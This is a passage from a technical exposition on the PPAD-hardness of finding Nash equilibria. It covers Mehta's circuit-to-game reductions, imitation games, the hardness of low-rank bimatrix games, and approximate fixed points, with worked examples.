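The outer gates produce the circuit's outputs, and feedback enters the inequalities only through these outputs. Since their probabilities are 0, all the feedback terms vanish, and the payoff of each gate's action depends only on its own probability and those of earlier gates. The probabilities add up to 1 and t = 0, so some gate's action has positive probability. Let i be the first such gate. All earlier gates have probability 0, so its action earns −uᵢ. This is negative, which is a contradiction. (In Mehta's preprint, the last line of this proof lacks the minus sign.)

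If t were 0 in the example, gate 2's action would earn −(u₁ + u₂) = −1, so u₂ would be 0. Then u₁ would be 1, and gate 1's action would earn −1, even though the extra action would earn 0.

Mehta's lecture slides separately state the requirement that, for every nonzero x ≥ 0, M must give some coordinate i with both xᵢ > 0 and (Mx)ᵢ > 0. Clipping ensures this. Without it, we could start from a circuit with no fixed point, such as x = max(0, λ + 1). Setting λ = x gives the inequality x ≥ x + 1, so M = 0 and b = 1. In the resulting game, the gate's action earns 2t and the extra action earns t. If t were positive, the gate's action would be strictly better and neither player would use the extra action. The game's only symmetric equilibrium therefore has t = 0, so no fixed point can be recovered from it.

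### From the symmetric game to an ordinary one

Finding a symmetric equilibrium of a symmetric game is therefore PPAD-hard. This doesn't yet show that finding an arbitrary equilibrium is hard, because a symmetric game can also have equilibria in which the players use different strategies. For example, suppose each player has two actions, and both players earn 1 if their actions differ and 0 if they match. Choosing different actions with certainty is an equilibrium, but not a symmetric one. In the only symmetric equilibrium, both players choose each action with probability 1/2.

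An imitation game removes the unwanted equilibria. The first player keeps the payoff matrix S, but the second player's payoff matrix is now the identity matrix I, so the second player earns 1 for choosing the same action as the first and 0 otherwise. In the example above, the first player still wants the actions to differ, while the second now wants them to match. This is the game of matching pennies, and in its only equilibrium both players choose each action with probability 1/2.

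This step comes from *Imitation Games and Computation* (McLennan and Tourky, 2008). The proof is short, and *Approximate Nash Equilibria of Imitation Games* (Murhekar and Mehta, 2020) gives it in full. Let (x, y) be an equilibrium of the game (S, I).

1. The second player's action j earns xⱼ, so yⱼ can be positive only if xⱼ is the largest entry of x. In particular, xⱼ is then positive.
2. The first player uses an action only if it is a best reply to y under the payoffs S. Every action that the second player uses is therefore also a best reply to y under S.
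3. This is exactly the condition for (y, y) to be a symmetric equilibrium of the symmetric game.

Conversely, if (y, y) is a symmetric equilibrium, let the first player choose uniformly at random among the actions that have positive probability in y, and let the second player play y. This is an equilibrium of (S, I) because the first player's actions are all best replies to y, and the second player cannot match the first with higher probability by using any other actions.

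For F(λ) = 1 − λ, the final bimatrix game is as follows, with the first player's payoff written first:

| | Gate 1 | Gate 2 | Extra |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gate 1** | −1, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| **Gate 2** | −1, 0 | −1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Extra** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The game's only equilibrium is x = (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and y = (1/4, 1/4, 1/2). The fixed point is the ratio y₂/y₃ = 1/2 in the second player's strategy.

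McLennan and Tourky credit Gale and colleagues with showing in 1950 how to turn any two-player game into a symmetric one. Finding an equilibrium of an imitation game is therefore as hard as finding one of an arbitrary two-player game.

### The size of the game

Addition and scaling gates need no actions of their own because the linear expressions Lᵢ incorporate them. A circuit with k outputs and r max gates before the final clipping gives a game with r + 2k + 1 actions per player. The payoffs are coefficients of these expressions and have only polynomially many digits.

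For example, if a colouring circuit has 10,000 gates and the grid has n = 100, the circuit built from it in the previous section needs at most 160,000 max gates to simulate the logic, 6,400 to read the digits, and fewer than a hundred for the rest. The game therefore has fewer than 170,000 actions per player, and any of its equilibria reveals a trichromatic square.

### Several fixed points

The tent map T(λ) = min(2λ, 2 − 2λ) has two fixed points, 0 and 2/3. We can write it as 2λ − 2·max(0, 2λ − 1), so after clipping there are three max gates:

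- x₁ = max(0, 2λ − 1)
- x₂ = max(0, 1 − 2λ + 2x₁)
- x₃ = max(0, 1 − x₂)

With λ = x₃, the matrix S is:

| Own action | Gate 1 | Gate 2 | Gate 3 | Extra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gate 1** | −1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Gate 2** | 2 | −1 | −2 | 2 |
| **Gate 3** | 0 | −1 | −1 | 2 |
| **Extra** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The symmetric game has exactly two symmetric equilibria, with strategies (0, 1/2, 0, 1/2) and (1/7, 1/7, 2/7, 3/7). Dividing the third probability by the fourth gives 0 for the first and 2/3 for the second.

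Applying the tent map 100 times takes 100 max gates, and the resulting function has 2¹⁰⁰ fixed points. With the two clipping gates and the extra action, the symmetric game has 103 actions and exactly 2¹⁰⁰ symmetric equilibria.

In the imitation game, each fixed point corresponds to exactly one strategy of the second player but may correspond to several strategies of the first, so several equilibria can give the same fixed point. At the tent map's fixed point 0, the second player uses (0, 1/2, 0, 1/2). Gate 3's action is also a best reply for the first player, although the second player never uses it. The first player can therefore use (0, 1/2, 0, 1/2), (0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3) or anything in between.

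### How the result was first proved

Finding an equilibrium of a bimatrix game was known to be PPAD-hard before Mehta's proof. Papadimitriou had shown in the 1990s that the problem is in PPAD, but whether it was PPAD-hard remained open for more than a decade. He listed it with factoring as one of the two "most concrete open problems" on the boundary of P.

Two facts gave reason to hope for a fast algorithm. First, as Chen and colleagues point out, progress on general two-player games had so far followed the same course as progress on zero-sum games. Von Neumann proved in 1928 that zero-sum games have equilibria. The simplex algorithm, which finds them but can take exponential time, followed over a decade later, and a polynomial-time algorithm for linear programming followed in 1979. General games already had Nash's theorem of 1950 and the Lemke–Howson algorithm of 1964, so a polynomial-time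 algorithm seemed likely to come next. Second, two-player games with rational payoffs always have a rational equilibrium, while games with three or more players may have only irrational ones.

*The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* (Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou, September 2005) gave the first hardness result, proving that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete for games with four or more players. Such games may have only irrational equilibria, so the theorem allows an exponentially small error. Chen and Deng, and independently Daskalakis and Papadimitriou, soon extended the result to three players. Chen and Deng then proved that the two-player case is also PPAD-complete, a few months after the original result.

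### Gates made of players

In the original proof, each value in an arithmetic circuit is the probability with which some player chooses "go" rather than "stop". Small games between these players do the arithmetic. In a shorter account of the proof, Daskalakis and colleagues describe a game for multiplication with four players, x, y, z and w. Let X, Y, Z and W be their probabilities of choosing "go". The payoffs make Z equal to XY:

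- w earns X·Y for "stop" and Z for "go";
- z earns more by doing the opposite of w.

If Z were larger than XY, w would choose "go", so z would choose "stop" and Z would be 0, a contradiction. If Z were smaller than XY, w would choose "stop", so z would choose "go" and Z would be 1, which is also a contradiction.

Similar games add or halve numbers. Together they compute a function F, and additional payoffs force the players who represent F's inputs to use the same probabilities as those who represent its outputs.

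No game can compare two numbers correctly in every case. If one could, we could connect its output to its input so that a value v has to be 1 when v < 1/2 and 0 when v ≥ 1/2. No number satisfies this, so the game would have no equilibrium, contradicting Nash's theorem. The comparison game may therefore give any output when its two inputs are equal, which is why the proof averages over nearby points.

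The resulting game has many players, but each interacts with only a few others. To reduce the number to three, Daskalakis and colleagues have three "lawyers" represent all the players. A lawyer with m clients has 2m actions, because each action picks one client and either "stop" or "go" for that client. The lawyers also play a separate, high-stakes generalization of rock-paper-scissors, which forces them to choose all their clients equally often.

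Two lawyers are enough for this method because, as Chen and Deng noticed, the construction only needs to multiply values by constants, not by each other. The multiplication game would need three. In that game, w's payoff depends on what x and y do together, and a lawyer acts for only one client at a time, so x and y need different lawyers and w needs a third. When w's payoff is X + Y, x and y contribute to it separately, so one lawyer can represent both of them and another can represent w.

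### Circuits with loops and approximate gates

Chen and Deng turn a circuit directly into a two-player game, without first building a game with many players. Chen and colleagues later gave the general version of the proof. They use the term "generalized circuits" for circuits with loops and approximate gates.

A generalized circuit with K nodes assigns each node a value between 0 and about 1/K. Its gates can produce a constant, copy a value, multiply it by a constant between 0 and 1, and add, subtract or compare two values. Other gates compute "and", "or" and "not", with values near 1/K representing 1 and values near 0 representing 0. Each gate may be wrong by up to ε = 1/K³. The comparison gate may give any output if its inputs differ by less than ε.

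The loops replace the fixed-point condition. For F(λ) = 1 − λ, we can use three nodes c, v and w, which gives a range of 1/3:

- c is the constant 1/3;
- v is c − w;
- w is a copy of v.

If the gates are exact, v = 1/3 − v, so v = 1/6. This is half of the range and represents λ = 1/2. But each of the three gates may be wrong by up to ε = 1/27, so v can be anywhere from 1/9 to 2/9, and the circuit guarantees only that λ is between 1/3 and 2/3. In larger circuits the errors matter much less, since ε is only 1/K² of the range.

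### The game for an addition gate

In Chen and colleagues' game, both players have two actions for every node v, which we can call "v on" and "v off". The node's value is the probability that the first player chooses "v on".

The payoffs start from a large version of matching pennies. If both players choose actions of the same node, the first player wins 2K³ from the second. Otherwise both get 0. In equilibrium, each player therefore chooses each node with total probability 1/K. These payoffs are the same for "on" and "off", so they don't affect how a player divides this probability between the two.

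Each gate then adds small bonuses that control this division. Suppose an addition gate has inputs v₁ and v₂ and output v. Its bonuses are:

| First player's action | Second player: v on | Second player: v off |
|---|---|---|
| **v₁ on** | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **v₂ on** | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **v on** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **v off** | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

The first player gets a bonus for matching the second player's choice between "v on" and "v off". The second player earns the sum of the values of v₁ and v₂ for choosing "v on", and the value of v for choosing "v off". The second player thus has the same role as w in the multiplication game.

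The proof assumes that both players use only actions whose payoffs are within ε of the best. There are two cases to rule out:

1. Suppose v exceeds v₁ + v₂ by more than ε. The second player then never chooses "v on", so all of the second player's probability for this node, about 1/K, is on "v off". This makes "v off" better for the first player by about 1/K, which is much more than ε. The first player therefore never chooses "v on", so v = 0, a contradiction.
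2. Suppose v is less than v₁ + v₂ by more than ε. The second player then chooses only "v on" for this node, so the first player does too. The value of v is therefore as large as it can be, about 1/K.

So v is within ε of v₁ + v₂ or 1/K, whichever is smaller. For example, if K = 10, v₁ = 0.02 and v₂ = 0.03, then v = 0.05, ignoring the errors. The second player is then indifferent between "v on" and "v off" and can choose each with probability 0.05, which makes the first player indifferent too.

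The gates don't interfere with one another, because no two gates have the same output node and each gate gives the players bonuses only for choosing the actions of its own output node. Every bonus is between 0 and 1, which is too small to move any node's total probability more than ε from 1/K in the large game. If the first player chose one node with a probability more than ε higher than another, the second player would lose over 2K³·ε = 2 more by choosing the more probable node than by choosing the other. Bonuses could make up for at most 1 of this, so the second player would never choose the more probable node. The first player would then do much better by choosing other nodes, which is a contradiction.

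### What each proof provides

The older proof works even for approximate equilibria, because its gates tolerate errors, its payoffs are small numbers, and every node has about the same total probability. Chen and colleagues could therefore show that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-hard even with a permitted error of 1/nᶜ, where n is the number of actions and c is any positive constant.

An approximate equilibrium of Mehta's game may give no information about the fixed points. When the circuit from the previous section extracts the highest digit of a coordinate, a gate can have a value of about 2ⁿ⁻¹L². For n = 100 this is more than 10³⁰, so the probability t of the extra action can be less than 10⁻³⁰. Recovering the gates' values requires dividing by t, which can multiply an error by more than 10³⁰. Mehta did not see an immediate way to extend the method to approximate equilibria.

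On the other hand, Mehta's proof is much shorter and almost preserves the number of solutions. A circuit with a single fixed point gives a symmetric game with a single symmetric equilibrium. The older proof guarantees only that every equilibrium leads to some solution of the original problem.

This makes it possible to study games with unique solutions. Etessami and Yannakakis showed that solving a simple stochastic game reduces to finding the unique fixed point of a Linear-FIXP circuit. Mehta concludes that finding the symmetric equilibrium of a symmetric game is at least as hard as solving a simple stochastic game, even when that equilibrium is unique. Despite considerable effort, nobody had found a polynomial-time algorithm for simple stochastic games when Mehta wrote.

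Mehta also gives a longer version of the construction, which keeps the rank of the game low by replacing the circuit with a linear program.

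## How close to zero-sum can the hard games be?

Linear programming solves zero-sum games quickly, while general bimatrix games are PPAD-hard. In *Games of fixed rank*, Kannan and Theobald proposed a scale between the two based on the rank of A + B, where A and B are the players' payoff matrices. Zero-sum games have rank 0. Games of rank 1 are also easy, and Mehta proved that games of rank 3 are as hard as the general case. Rank 2 is the only case that no published proof has settled.

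### What the rank measures

A matrix has rank at most r if it is a sum of r matrices of the form abᵀ, whose entry in row i and column j is the product aᵢbⱼ. So in a game of rank 1, the two players' payoffs at row i and column j add up to aᵢbⱼ.

*Fast Algorithms for Rank-1 Bimatrix Games* (Adsul, Garg and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from trade. A seller chooses the quality aᵢ of a product, and a buyer chooses the quantity bⱼ. The price may depend on both choices in any way, but it cancels when we add the payoffs, because the seller receives what the buyer pays. If production costs the seller αaᵢbⱼ and the goods are worth βaᵢbⱼ to the buyer, the payoffs add up to (β − α)aᵢbⱼ, so the game has rank 1.

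The rank matters because an equilibrium is a solution of an optimization problem in which A + B supplies the only products of variables. The task is to choose mixed strategies x and y and numbers u and v that

maximize xᵀ(A + B)y − u − v,

subject to (Ay)ᵢ ≤ u for every i and (xᵀB)ⱼ ≤ v for every j.

The constraints make u at least as large as the best payoff available to the first player, and v at least as large as the best available to the second. The players earn xᵀAy and xᵀBy, so the objective is never positive, and it is zero exactly at an equilibrium. In a zero-sum game the product term vanishes, which leaves a linear program. In a game of rank 1 the term is a single product, (x·a)(b·y), and in a game of rank r it is a sum of r such products. Maximizing even one product of two linear expressions under linear constraints is NP-hard in general.

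The rank is the number of these products, regardless of their size, so it only roughly measures distance from zero-sum. Adding tiny random numbers to the payoffs of a zero-sum game usually gives a game of full rank. Doubling the second player's payoffs in a zero-sum game doesn't change either player's best replies, but A + B becomes −A, which can also have full rank. The resulting game is still easy to solve because it is strategically zero-sum, a class that *Two Algorithms for Computing Exact and Approximate Nash Equilibria in Bimatrix Games* (2019) lists among those with polynomial-time algorithms.

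The rank of A + B is also different from the ranks of A and B. Polynomial-time algorithms exist for games in which A or B has constant rank, but, as Mehta points out, these games don't include all zero-sum games. When both ranks are low, finding every equilibrium can be practical. *Computing all Nash equilibria of low-rank bi-matrix games* (2025) reports tests on random 500 × 500 games in which both matrices have rank 2. Once a game had been reduced to a smaller form, solving it took about ten seconds on average.

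### Rank 1: a search through zero-sum games

*Rank-1 Bi-matrix Games* (2010), by Adsul, Garg, Mehta and Sohoni, gave the first polynomial-time algorithm for rank-1 games. The later version by Adsul and colleagues works as follows.

In a game of rank 1, B = −A + abᵀ. If the first player uses x, the term abᵀ gives the second player a bonus of (x·a)bⱼ for choosing action j. If we guess that x·a equals some number λ, we can replace this bonus with λbⱼ, which doesn't depend on x. We can also subtract λbⱼ from all the first player's payoffs against action j. This changes them all by the same amount, so the first player's best replies stay the same. The result is a zero-sum game, which linear programming solves. If its solution satisfies x·a = λ, it is also an equilibrium of the original game.

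A binary search finds the right λ. Since x·a is a weighted average of the entries of a, it lies between the smallest and largest entries, and we start with these as the ends of the search interval. If the midpoint λ gives x·a ≥ λ, the interval contains a correct value at or above λ, and otherwise it contains one below λ. This works because the solutions of the zero-sum games form a connected path as λ increases. The path has finitely many linear pieces, so once the interval is small enough, solving a linear program gives the exact answer.

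For example, if matching pennies gives the second player a bonus of 1 when both coins show heads, then A + B has a single nonzero entry, so its rank is 1, and x·a is the probability that the first player shows heads. If the second player instead receives a bonus of λ for showing heads whatever the first player does, the first player shows heads with probability 1/2 + λ/4 in equilibrium. The guess λ = 1/2 is too low because it gives 5/8, and λ = 3/4 is too high because it gives 11/16. Solving λ = 1/2 + λ/4 gives λ = 2/3. In the equilibrium of the game with the bonus of 1, the first player shows heads with probability 2/3 and the second with probability 1/2.

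Kannan and Theobald had found a rank-1 game whose equilibria are not connected to one another, which suggested that rank-1 games might be hard to solve. Bernhard von Stengel later showed in *Rank-1 Games With Exponentially Many Nash Equilibria* (2012) that a rank-1 game can have exponentially many equilibria. The binary search finds one equilibrium but does not determine whether there are others. Adsul and colleagues left open whether all of them can be found in time polynomial in the combined size of the input and output.

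The same substitution turns a rank-2 game into a family of rank-1 games, but the binary search no longer works. A rank-1 game can have several separate equilibria for the same λ, so the solutions at the two ends of the interval may lie on different branches, with no correct value between them. Adsul and colleagues give an example in which the search fails for this reason.

### Approximate equilibria at any fixed rank

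Kannan and Theobald showed that approximate equilibria are easy to find at any fixed rank. For an n × n game of rank k whose payoffs take L bits to write, their algorithm runs in time (L/ε)ᵏ multiplied by a polynomial in n.

The optimization problem above shows why such an algorithm is possible. In a game of rank k, the objective contains k products of the form (x·a)(b·y), with different vectors a and b in each. If we knew the k numbers x·a, the problem would be a linear program. We can try every combination of these numbers on a fine grid, and one combination will be nearly right. There are roughly (1/ε)ᵏ combinations, which is polynomial in 1/ε for fixed k but exponential in k. An exact equilibrium may require an exponentially small ε, so this method doesn't find one quickly.

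Kannan and Theobald therefore asked whether an exact equilibrium can also be found in polynomial time when the rank is fixed. Mehta showed that it cannot for rank 3 and above, unless every problem in PPAD can be solved in polynomial time.

### Why a different construction is needed

The game built in the previous section does not have low rank. For F(λ) = 1 − λ, the payoff matrices S and I add up to a 3 × 3 matrix of rank 3, the highest possible. For larger circuits, the rank can grow with the number of gates. According to Mehta, the small games used to represent gates in older proofs also inevitably lead to high rank.

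Mehta's second construction starts by turning the evaluation of the circuit into a linear program. Linear programs correspond to zero-sum games, so most of the resulting game can be zero-sum. It differs from a zero-sum game only in the parts that connect the outputs back to the inputs and represent the constants.

### A linear program that evaluates the circuit

As before, every max gate computes xᵢ = max(0, Lᵢ), where Lᵢ is a linear expression in the values of earlier gates and the circuit's inputs λ₁, …, λₖ. This time we leave the inputs as separate parameters. The conditions xᵢ ≥ 0 and xᵢ ≥ Lᵢ are linear, but we also have to force xᵢ to equal 0 or Lᵢ. Mehta does this by choosing positive coefficients c₁, …, cₘ and minimizing c₁x₁ + … + cₘxₘ.

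The costs have to be chosen carefully, because setting an early gate too high may allow later gates to be lower. For F(λ) = 1 − λ, the gates are x₁ = max(0, λ) and x₂ = max(0, 1 − x₁), so the constraints besides x₁, x₂ ≥ 0 are

x₁ ≥ λ and x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.

At λ = 0.3, the correct values are (0.3, 0.7). With costs (1, 1) on the two gates, the wrong values (1, 0) have the same total cost as the correct ones. With costs (1, 2), the wrong values have a lower total cost. With costs (2, 1), the correct values are the only optimum, with a total cost of 1.3.

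An early gate must therefore cost more than anything that could be saved at later gates by raising it. To compute such costs, we move all the gate variables to the left of each constraint:

xᵢ + (sum of gᵢⱼxⱼ over earlier gates j) ≥ a constant plus multiples of the inputs.

We then work backwards from the last gate, computing two numbers for each gate i:

- cᵢ = 1 + the sum of |gⱼᵢ|βⱼ over all later gates j
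- βᵢ = cᵢ + the sum of |gⱼᵢ|βⱼ over all later gates j

The last gate has no later gates, so cₘ = βₘ = 1. In the example, c₂ = β₂ = 1 and g₂₁ = 1, so c₁ = 1 + 1 = 2.

The number βⱼ is an upper bound on the total cost of raising xⱼ by 1, including any increases that this forces at later gates. With these costs, the linear program's only optimal solution is the list of values that the circuit computes. Mehta proves this using the dual program, but there is also a direct argument:

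1. Suppose that a solution satisfies the constraints but xᵢ is larger than max(0, Lᵢ). We can lower xᵢ by a small amount δ without violating its own constraints, which saves cᵢδ.
2. This may violate the constraint of a later gate j by up to |gⱼᵢ|δ. We repair it by raising xⱼ, and then repair any later constraints that this affects. All the repairs together cost at most the sum of |gⱼᵢ|βⱼδ over the later gates, which is (cᵢ − 1)δ.
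3. The total cost falls by at least δ, so the solution was not optimal. In an optimal solution, every gate therefore has xᵢ = max(0, Lᵢ), and the circuit's values are the only ones with this property.

An optimal solution exists because the circuit's values satisfy the constraints and the cost is never negative. The costs may grow exponentially with the number of gates, but they need only polynomially many bits. The argument works for every choice of inputs, so one list of costs is enough.

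### From the linear program to a game

Every linear program has a dual, which has one variable for each constraint of the original. Here the dual has a variable yᵢ ≥ 0 for each gate's constraint xᵢ ≥ Lᵢ. In the example, its constraints are y₁ + y₂ ≤ 2 and y₂ ≤ 1, where the numbers on the right are the costs. If x and y satisfy the constraints of their programs, both are optimal exactly when

- yᵢ > 0 only if xᵢ = Lᵢ;
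- xᵢ > 0 only if the dual constraint for gate i holds with equality.

These conditions resemble the best-reply condition for an equilibrium. Mehta therefore builds a game in which the first player's strategy represents x and the second player's represents y. This takes three steps:

1. Multiply each variable xᵢ by its cost, so that all the costs become 1. If G is the matrix of coefficients gᵢⱼ, with ones on the diagonal, this divides column i of G by cᵢ. Call the new matrix H. The dual constraints become Hᵀy ≤ 1 in every coordinate.
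2. Replace each input in the constraints on x by the output that it must equal. The constraints become H′x ≥ b, where H′ differs from H only in the columns of the k output gates, and b contains the constants. The dual constraints still use H.
3. Give each player an extra action, as in the symmetric game, to represent the constants 1 and b.

If both players choose gate actions, the first player's payoffs are the entries of Hᵀ and the second player's are those of −H′ᵀ. If both choose the extra action, each earns 1. If only the first player chooses the extra action, that player earns 0 and the second earns bⱼ + 1 for choosing gate j's action. If only the second player chooses it, both earn 0.

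For F(λ) = 1 − λ, this gives the following game:

| | Gate 1 | Gate 2 | Extra |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gate 1** | 1/2, −1/2 | 1/2, −1/2 | 0, 0 |
| **Gate 2** | 0, 1 | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |
| **Extra** | 0, 1 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Its only equilibrium is x = (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) and y = (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Against y, each of the first player's actions earns 1/3. Against x, each of the second player's actions earns 0.4:

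- gate 1: −0.2 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.4
- gate 2: −0.2 − 0.2 + 0.8 = 0.4
- extra: 0.4

Dividing the first player's probability for the output gate by that for the extra action gives the fixed point, 0.2/0.4 = 1/2.

The same calculation works in general. Suppose the first and second players choose their extra actions with positive probabilities s and t. The first player's extra action has payoff t and the second player's has payoff s, and as in the symmetric game, these must be the highest payoffs available to each player. Dividing the second player's probabilities by t therefore gives the dual's conditions, and dividing the first player's by s gives the conditions on x. Together, these conditions imply that x solves the linear program with the outputs fed back as inputs, so the outputs form a fixed point.

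### Why both extra actions have positive probability

We still have to exclude equilibria in which s or t is 0. The proof again uses the clipping gates, along with the fact that the first player's payoff matrix is upper triangular (all entries below the diagonal are 0).

1. The first player always has an action with a positive payoff. Take the last action that the second player uses. The first player's action of the same name earns a positive amount against it and 0 against all earlier actions.
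2. Suppose s = 0. The second player's extra action then earns 0, so no action that the second player uses can earn less. If the first player used an output gate's action, it would have to earn the highest, positive payoff. It earns something only when the second player chooses the same gate, so the second player would have to use that gate's action too. But the clipping constraint makes this action's payoff negative, which is a contradiction.
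3. The first player therefore uses no output gate's action. Without these actions there is no feedback, and the second player earns exactly what the first player loses. This amount is negative, although the extra action would earn 0. So s cannot be 0.
4. Since s is positive, the extra action is a best reply for the first player. It earns t, so t equals the first player's highest payoff, which is positive.

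### Hardness from rank 3 upwards

When we add the payoff matrices A and B, Hᵀ and −H′ᵀ cancel except where feedback changed H. Each of the k outputs contributes one nonzero row, and the first player's extra action contributes another, so A + B has rank at most k + 1. In the example, its rows are (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0) and (1, 2, 2), so its rank is 2.

Finding a fixed point of a Linear-FIXP circuit with two inputs is PPAD-hard, so finding an equilibrium is PPAD-hard in games of rank 3 or any higher constant rank. The result holds even if one payoff matrix is triangular, because the reduction always makes the first player's matrix triangular.

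The hard games are close to zero-sum in rank but not in the size of their payoffs. They are exactly zero-sum unless the first player chooses one of three particular actions. In the earlier example with up to about 170,000 actions per player, only three rows of A + B have nonzero entries. Those entries can exceed 10³⁰, while the first player's payoffs never exceed 1.

The first player's equilibrium strategies correspond one-to-one to the circuit's fixed points. If the circuit has only one fixed point, the first player has a single equilibrium strategy and the second player's equilibrium strategies form a convex set. Mehta concludes that finding an equilibrium of a bimatrix game is at least as hard as solving a simple stochastic game, even when the equilibria form a convex set, as they do in zero-sum games.

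### Symmetric equilibria of symmetric games

A standard construction turns any bimatrix game into a symmetric one. Each player of the new game has all the actions of both old players, and the payoff matrix is

S = [0 A; Bᵀ 0],

where the semicolon separates the upper and lower blocks. In a symmetric equilibrium, the probabilities of the two groups of actions, each rescaled to add up to 1, give an equilibrium of the original game. The matrix S + Sᵀ contains A + B and its transpose in separate blocks, so its rank is twice that of A + B. Mehta concludes that finding a symmetric equilibrium is PPAD-hard for symmetric games of rank 6 and above.

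The conversion requires each player to have an action with a positive payoff against every strategy of the other, because otherwise a symmetric equilibrium might use only one group of actions. In Mehta's games, the first player always has such an action, and the second player can always earn at least 0. Subtracting a small enough positive constant from every entry of A and adding it to every entry of B therefore meets the condition for both players without changing A + B.

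Linear programming solves symmetric games of rank 0. Mehta, Vazirani and Yazdanbod (2014), in *Settling Some Open Problems on 2-Player Symmetric Nash Equilibria*, gave a polynomial-time algorithm for finding a symmetric equilibrium when the rank is 1. The earlier rank-1 algorithm wasn't enough because it may return an equilibrium in which the players use different strategies.

The algorithm writes the payoff matrix as K + ½cdᵀ, where K is the payoff matrix of a symmetric zero-sum game. If we guess λ = d·x, action i earns (Kx)ᵢ + ½λcᵢ, which is linear in x. Finding the right λ is then a fixed-point problem in one variable, which binary search solves.

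### What is known about rank 2

Mehta's construction also produces games of rank 2, but only from circuits with one input, whose fixed points are easy to find. These games can still have exponentially many equilibria, for example when the circuit computes the repeated tent map.

To prove that games of rank 2 are hard, one could try to remove the rank that the extra action adds. Mehta notes that if fixed-point problems defined by linear programs with k parameters reduced to games of rank k instead of k + 1, the problems with two parameters would give hard games of rank 2.

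Adsul and colleagues, citing a 2019 personal communication, report that Xi Chen and Dimitris Paparas claimed a proof that rank 2 is PPAD-hard. As of December 2026, no proof appears to have been published. *Finding a Nash equilibrium of a random win-lose game in expected polynomial time* (2025) still lists hardness only for rank 3 and above. The claim is plausible, since the known algorithm for rank 1 fails at rank 2, but rank 2 should count as open until others can check a proof.

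| Rank | Finding any equilibrium | Finding a symmetric equilibrium of a symmetric game |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| 1 | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| 2 | Open; unpublished claim of PPAD-hardness | Open |
| 3 to 5 | PPAD-hard | Open |
| 6 or more | PPAD-hard | PPAD-hard |

For symmetric games, ranks 2 to 5 also appear to be unresolved. Mehta and colleagues gave reasons to think that none of these cases has a polynomial-time algorithm, but did not prove it. A proof that ordinary games of rank 2 are hard would probably settle part of this range, because converting them to symmetric games doubles the rank. Symmetric games of rank 4 would then also be hard, provided the condition on positive payoffs can be met without raising the rank.

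## How rough an approximation is still hard to find?

Most applications don't need an exact fixed point, but even rough approximations can be hard to find. For functions with two inputs, it is PPAD-hard to find a point that the function moves by at most 0.49 in each coordinate, which is almost half the width of the unit square. For games, how rough an approximation is still hard to find depends on the number of players and how they interact.

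All the results on fixed points in this section concern weak ε-fixed points, which F moves by at most ε in every coordinate.

### Small errors and many inputs

The two-input construction already tolerates some error. Its argument still works if the 16 moves add up to less than 1 in each coordinate instead of exactly 0, so any point that F moves by less than 1/16 of a grid step reveals a trichromatic square. But the grid has 2ⁿ points along each side, so shrinking it to the unit square reduces the permitted error to about 2⁻ⁿ/16, which is about 5·10⁻³² for n = 100.

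To allow larger errors, Mehta uses a coarse grid with many dimensions. Chen and colleagues had shown that a k-dimensional version of the colouring problem is PPAD-hard even with eight points along each side, as long as k can grow. This version has k + 1 colours, where colour i moves a point one step forward along the i-th axis and colour 0 moves it one step back along every axis. The task is to find k + 1 corners of a single unit cube that together have all the colours.

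The circuit takes k⁴ samples along a diagonal. At most k of them are poorly positioned, one for each coordinate, and the others round down to corners of one cube. Let Wᵢ be the number of well-positioned samples with colour i. If all the moves add up to less than 1 in every coordinate, each Wᵢ differs from W₀ by at most k. Now suppose that a colour is missing:

- If W₀ = 0, every other Wᵢ is at most k, so there are at most k² well-positioned samples.
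- If another colour is missing, W₀ is at most k and the remaining counts are at most 2k, so there are at most 2k² − k.

At least k⁴ − k samples are well positioned, which is more than either bound, so no colour is missing. An average move of less than 1/k⁴ is therefore small enough to reveal a solution, and shrinking the grid to the unit cube divides this threshold only by 7. So finding a weak ε-fixed point is PPAD-hard when ε is inverse-polynomial, that is, 1 divided by some polynomial in the size of the circuit.

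### Moves that do not shrink with the grid

With two inputs, the permitted error is tiny because each move is only one grid step long. But the colours only have to determine the direction of a move, and its length can be anything, so Deligkas and colleagues use a constant length w, however fine the grid is.

Such long moves could take points near the edge of the square outside it, and clipping the moves could create false solutions. Deligkas and colleagues prevent this with the wide border described earlier, which here has width w. Points in the middle have room to move, and the colours in the border make points there move away from the nearby edge.

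The border can take up almost the whole square, because the grid in the middle can be as fine as we like. If w = 0.49, the middle region is 0.02 wide. Adding six binary digits to each coordinate makes the grid 64 times finer, so the original grid takes up about 1/64 of the width and fits in the middle region.

Deligkas and colleagues also change the directions. Let c = √2 − 1, which is about 0.414. In units of w, the moves are:

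| Colour | Mehta's move | New move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (−1, −1) | (−1, −c) |
| 1 | (1, 0) | (1, −c) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

The aim is to make every average move as large as possible when a colour is missing. With Mehta's moves, one part colour 0 and two parts colour 2 average to (−1/3, 1/3), so a point could move by only w/3 without being near a trichromatic square. With the new moves, some coordinate always changes by at least cw:

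- If colour 2 is missing, the second coordinate of the average is always −c.
- If colour 0 is missing, let t be the share of colour 1. The average is (t, 1 − t − ct) = (t, 1 − √2·t). If t ≥ c, the first coordinate is at least c. If t < c, the second is greater than 1 − √2·c = 1 − (2 − √2) = c.
- If colour 1 is missing, the same calculation works with the sign of the first coordinate reversed.

Up to two samples may still be poorly positioned. Suppose that there are r samples and a colour is missing. The well-positioned samples, of which there are at least r − 2, contribute at least c(r − 2) to the total in some coordinate. The poorly positioned ones can cancel at most 2 of this. The average is therefore at least

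(c(r − 2) − 2)/r = c − 2√2/r,

because 2c + 2 = 2√2. With enough samples, this is as close to c as we like. A rational number slightly different from √2 works too, so the circuit can use rational constants.

Any point that F moves by a constant less than cw therefore reveals a trichromatic square. Since w can be any constant below 1/2, finding a weak ε-fixed point with two inputs is PPAD-hard for every constant ε below

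(√2 − 1)/2 ≈ 0.2071.

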